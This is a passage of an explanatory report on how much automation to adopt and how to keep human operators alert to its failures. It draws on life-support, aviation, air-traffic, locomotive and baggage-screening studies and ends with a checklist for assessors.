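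In the life-support simulation, Manzey and colleagues found that people identified a fault in 28.3 seconds with an aid that only gave a diagnosis and in 20.9 seconds with one that also carried out the repair, a gain of 7.4 seconds. The rest of this example is hypothetical. Suppose the second aid raises the share of wrong diagnoses that people follow from 40 to 50 percent, and each one they follow stops production for an hour (3,600 seconds). The second aid then adds an average loss of 360 seconds per wrong diagnosis, so the extra automation breaks even when the aid is wrong in 7.4/360 of faults, about 2.1 percent or 1 in 49. The extra automation saves 3.8 seconds per fault overall if the aid is wrong once in 100 faults, but loses 10.6 seconds per fault if the aid is wrong once in 20.

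If failure training halves the rise in misses, from ten percentage points to five, the break-even rate doubles to about 4.1 percent. The halving is an assumption too, because no one has compared the effect of failure training at two degrees of automation.

### How far to trust each number

The rise in misses is the least certain input. In the experiment, 6 of 14 people followed the wrong diagnosis with the less automated aid and 5 of 14 with the more automated one. These counts are compatible with anything from a fall in misses of about 38 percentage points to a rise of about 26. A rise of 26 points would put the break-even rate at 0.8 percent, but if misses didn't rise, the more automated aid would be better however often it failed.

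The gain is also less certain than it looks, because the 7.4 seconds saved came from less checking. The time saved also counts as production time only if someone can use it. If the operator uses only half of it, the break-even rate falls to about 1 percent.

The rule also assumes that a miss causes the same loss with either aid, but a system that carries out its own decisions can do more damage before anyone intervenes. The buyer should then calculate the expected loss for each system separately and compare the difference with the gain. If a miss loses 3,600 seconds with the first aid and 4,500 with the second, the break-even rate drops from 2.1 to 0.9 percent.

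The size of the loss matters most when failures can be catastrophic. The table uses the same gain and rise in misses as the example and varies only the loss from a miss. The last column shows how many consecutive correct diagnoses a buyer would need to see to be 95 percent confident that the aid's failure rate is below the break-even rate.

| Cost of one miss | Break-even failure rate | Correct diagnoses needed |
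|---|---|---|
| One hour of production | 1 in 49 | about 145 |
| One day | 1 in 1,170 | about 3,500 |
| One year | 1 in 426,000 | about 1.3 million |

A buyer could run the first test in a few weeks, but most organisations could not run the last. For the most serious losses, then, no one can show by testing alone that the failure rate is low enough.

Averages from past incidents can hide this problem. Suppose 99 in 100 misses cause a one-hour loss and the other causes a one-year loss. The average loss is then about 89 hours, nearly all from the one-year loss, and the break-even rate is about 1 in 4,300. But a record of 50 past misses has a 60 percent chance of containing no one-year losses. A buyer who relied on a record without one would put the break-even rate at 1 in 49.

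Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, similarly multiply the probability of a failure by the chance that it leads to harm at a given level of automation and by the severity of the harm. Under their assumptions, the best level of automation falls as severity rises. They illustrate this with Knight Capital, an American trading firm that installed faulty software in August 2012. The software traded by itself for 45 minutes and lost $440 million before anyone stopped it.

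Srivastava and Sah assume that the firm could have lost at most about $500 million and that a failure had a 90 percent chance of causing harm. They then infer that the installation had a 98 percent chance of failing by treating the actual loss as the expected loss. This does not follow, because a single loss cannot show how likely it was. They estimate that closer human oversight would have cut the expected loss to about $74 million, which relies on the 98 percent figure and on an assumed 15 percent chance that a failure would then cause harm. Their estimate of $45 million with better testing simply assumes that testing would have cut the chance of failure to 10 percent. The case is better evidence of how much a rare failure can cost than of how to prevent one.

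Knight Capital nearly ran out of capital and another company acquired it. For losses that it might not survive, an organisation may prefer to set a minimum detection rate that staff must reach even when the automation is down, rather than rely on a good average result. In Gan and Gan's mathematical model, requiring staff to catch at least half of all errors during an outage adds nothing to the organisation's costs with the two weaker automatic checkers. With the best checker, the requirement adds about 15 percent, because the organisation would otherwise have let its staff's skills lapse.

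The short rule also leaves out false alarms, which can outnumber real ones when faults are rare. Suppose 1 check in 1,000 involves a fault, and an alarm catches 99 percent of faults but also sounds in 2 percent of normal checks. There will be about 20 false alarms for every real one. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a study of cockpit warnings, notes that frequent false alarms can lead operators to ignore an aid altogether. If one system produces more false alarms than the other, the buyer should subtract the losses they cause from the gain.

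### What a safeguard is worth

By the same arithmetic, a safeguard is worth having if the time it adds to each task is less than the failure rate times the reduction in the miss rate times the time lost per miss. With a failure rate of 1 in 100 and an hour lost per miss, a safeguard that cuts misses from 50 to 40 percent of failures is worth up to 3.6 seconds per task. If a day is lost per miss, it is worth up to 86 seconds. An employer could therefore reasonably reject a five-second check in a plant where a miss loses an hour but require it in one where a miss loses a day.

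#### Leaving the choice of action to the person

People who have to choose an action must first understand the situation, and in doing so they may notice that the automation is wrong. There is only limited evidence that people become much more vulnerable once the machine chooses for them, but one experiment with pilots suggests that keeping the final decision helps them stay attentive. In *Task Partitioning Effects in Semi Automated Human Machine System Performance* (2014), pilots always steered and monitored by hand while a computer helped with targeting. With partial automation, the computer located and identified the target, and the pilot decided whether to release the weapon. With full automation, the computer handled the whole targeting task. Pilots responded faster on the monitoring task with partial automation.

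This result concerns attention to another task, so it does not show whether the pilots would have noticed a wrongly identified target. It is still useful to designers because it suggests that operators can keep a small role in one task without paying less attention to the others.

A confirmation button may not be enough to keep that role. The most automated life-support aid had one, and some people still confirmed a wrong diagnosis. A designer could instead ask operators to enter their own choice before the machine displays its recommendation. Every task would then take longer, so the designer should first test whether this reduces errors enough to justify the extra time.

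#### Returning the task to manual control

Periods of manual work may draw the operator's attention back to the instruments within minutes, and over months they can keep up the skills the operator will need if the automation stops.

In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested the short-term effect of temporarily returning an automated task to manual control. Partway through a simulated flight, participants took over engine monitoring for ten minutes. After the automation resumed, these participants detected more of its failures.

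An earlier experiment, reported in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), looked for side effects of switching a task between manual and automated control. In ten-minute blocks, 24 people steered, watched gauges and managed fuel. For three groups of six, the researchers automated one of the tasks in the middle block of a manual, automated, manual sequence, repeated four times. A fourth group never had automation. Automating one task generally helped people with the others, though the benefit faded with practice, and there was no lasting loss when the task became manual again.

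With only six people in each group, a modest loss could have gone unnoticed. The switching also did not make people thorough supervisors. They reported only 50 percent of the irregularities in the automated steering, 40 percent in the gauge monitoring and 25 percent in the fuel management. These figures are rough because the researchers did not ask for reports after every block.

Regulators already require manual practice to protect skills over longer periods. Gan and Gan describe the American rules. A licensed reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter, or else complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming. An airline pilot must have made three takeoffs and landings in the aircraft type within the past 90 days. Some evidence suggests that recent practice matters. Among 126 airline pilots, it predicted the quality of a manual approach better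 than total flying experience did.

However, these rules are mostly about the amount of practice, and a pilot can meet the landing requirement without practising the skills most at risk. Gan and Gan cite a simulator study by Casner and colleagues in which pilots who relied on automation kept their hand-flying skills better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires. Practice should therefore include working out where the aircraft is and what to do next. It should also begin well before anyone needs those skills. If staff lose 10 percent of their skill in each period and new training takes four periods to count, they must start about 37 percent above the required level.

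The main drawback of manual practice is that people make more mistakes by hand. In the life-support experiment, the manual group misdiagnosed about 9 percent of faults after some practice, while the aids were almost always right. Suppose operators diagnosed one fault in six by hand and each misdiagnosis wasted an hour. If the aid were wrong once in 100 faults and operators followed half of its wrong diagnoses, the manual work would add about 50 seconds per fault, averaged over all faults. A ten-point reduction in misses would save only 3.6 seconds per fault. When the aid is much more accurate than the person, manual practice belongs in a simulator or in periods when mistakes do little harm.

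#### Lowering automation when vigilance falls

Adaptive automation changes how much it does in response to the task or the operator, rather than on a timetable. Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues (2019), in *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation*, tried this with 14 professional air traffic controllers. Each supervised simulated traffic around Munich airport in two 45-minute sessions, one with the automation fixed at a high level and one with it adapting to the controller.

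In the adaptive session, the system estimated the controller's vigilance from electrodes on his scalp and reviewed the estimate every five minutes. If his vigilance had been mostly low, the system made him accept aircraft and resolve conflicts himself. When his vigilance recovered, the automation resumed those tasks.

By this measure, controllers had low vigilance for 39 percent of the adaptive session and 60 percent of the other session. Between the first and last five minutes, their vigilance scores fell by 21.4 percent with adaptive automation and 49.9 percent without it. Controllers also looked at new aircraft sooner in the adaptive session.

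None of this shows that they would have caught more failures. Di Flumeri and colleagues had no measure of performance, since the controllers had almost nothing to do when the automation was in charge. To calibrate the vigilance score, the researchers recorded each controller during a dull 15-minute session and assumed that vigilance was high in the first five minutes and low in the last five. A high score therefore means that a controller's brain activity resembles that at the start of the session. Giving controllers more to do could raise the score even if they became no better at noticing problems.

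Controllers may have looked at aircraft sooner at the lower level of automation because the task and the display led them to. They had to accept each new aircraft by hand, and the system highlighted any that they had not looked at for some time.

It is also unclear whether the electrodes added anything. Di Flumeri and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test automation that changed at random moments. If that worked equally well, a timer could replace the 15 electrodes and the individual calibration. (Four of the ten authors worked for the company BrainSigns and had patented the algorithm behind the score, which is another reason to want an independent test.)

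Even with a perfect measure of vigilance, the designer would face a difficult choice, because this system gives people extra work when they are least alert. A bored controller may welcome the work, but an exhausted one may need relief. The designer should test the changeover by having a conflict develop just as the controller takes the tasks back.

#### Monitoring the operator in locomotive cabs

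A simpler system could watch the operator and sound a warning without changing the automation. Some cars already have cameras that do this. In *Ensuring the Safe Operation of Automated or Partially Automated Locomotives*, a study for the US Federal Railroad Administration, Dunn, Miller and colleagues (2026) tested a fixed camera and eye-tracking glasses in a locomotive simulator. Nine passenger train drivers made long, uneventful night runs in front of the camera, and five of them also wore the glasses.

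The camera tracked eyelids well when drivers were not wearing the glasses, so it might detect someone falling asleep. It was much worse at detecting where drivers were looking. It tracked their pupils poorly for more than half of every session, and once lost track of a driver's head for over four minutes.

Movement caused much of the trouble. Drivers stood up and moved around, especially when getting tired and trying to stay awake, so the camera tended to lose track of them when a warning would have been most useful. It also could not distinguish a driver who had stood up from one who had collapsed. The glasses moved with the driver but slipped, and once recorded a driver's eyes as closed for more than three minutes when the video showed otherwise.

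The camera recorded 64 periods of apparent inattention longer than ten seconds, but 58 of them came from the five drivers who also wore glasses. The glasses' infrared lights may have interfered with the camera, so many of these detections could be false. Dunn and colleagues did not compare the readings with how well the drivers spotted the obstructions planted beside the track, which would have shown whether the devices could identify a driver who was missing things.

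They concluded that neither system was ready for use in real cabs. Several cameras might solve the problem of movement but would cost more. Drivers may also object to constant filming, especially if they fear managers will use the recordings to punish them.

#### Planting test events in normal work

Airports test baggage screeners during ordinary shifts. The X-ray software occasionally adds the image of a weapon to the picture of a real bag, and shows that it was a test after the screener has made a decision. This measures directly whether screeners detect weapons, which a camera watching them cannot do. It also makes weapons appear more often, and people tend to detect a larger share of signals when signals are more frequent. As long as screeners cannot tell tests from real threats, they should become more likely to notice both.

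If software also marks suspicious items, the planted images have to include some that it leaves unmarked and some harmless items that it marks by mistake. Otherwise the test measures only whether the screener agrees with the software when it is right. Field results would be especially useful because *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* notes that researchers have mainly studied such aids in laboratories with students.

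The planted events should also cover different types of failure. A review of failure detection research by MITRE, an American research organisation, describes work by Curry and Gai that divides the response to a failure into detecting it, identifying it and correcting it. An assessor who scores these steps separately can tell whether an operator needs to look more often or to learn more about the system. Curry and Gai also thought that operators under stress have more trouble with gradual failures than with sudden ones, and more trouble with readings that become less variable than with readings that become more variable. A good set of tests would therefore include a slow drift and a gauge that freezes.

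Results for one person take a long time to accumulate. A screener who catches 16 of 20 planted threats could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 56 to 94 percent. If 30 screeners together catch 480 of 600, the group's rate is between about 77 and 83 percent. A manager can use monthly results to see whether a team is getting worse, but should not discipline an individual based on one bad month.

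Testing operators with simulated problems during real work suits jobs made up of separate decisions, such as examining bags, medical images or proposed software changes, because the employer can cancel a test before it has consequences. It is dangerous in a running plant, where an operator who believes a false pressure reading may open a real valve, and one who suspects that a real alarm is a test may ignore it. Plants and railways should use simulators for these tests unless their engineers can guarantee that no response will affect the real process.

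### A checklist for assessors

The choice of automation was probably justified if the organisation can show that:

- it compared the chosen system with the next less automated one, in routine work and at the first failure;
- it estimated the gain, the failure rate, the rise in misses and the loss per miss before buying, and recorded where each number came from;
- the extra automation still pays with the highest plausible failure rate and rise in misses;
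- it considered the worst possible loss separately from the average, and set a minimum detection rate if that loss would be unacceptable;
- staff have recently done the task without the automation to an acceptable standard;
- each safeguard reduced missed failures in a test, and its cost was worth the reduction.

Several signs suggest that monitoring is failing:

- operators miss more planted events than before, or their slowest responses are getting slower;
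- they skip readings or actions that are necessary to test a recommendation, even if they still make many other checks;
- they accept wrong recommendations as quickly as right ones;
- they cannot say what a reading was just after looking at it, or what it should have been;
- they find problems only after an alarm, although the primary instruments showed them earlier;
- the number of decisions per person has grown so much that there is no longer time to check them properly.
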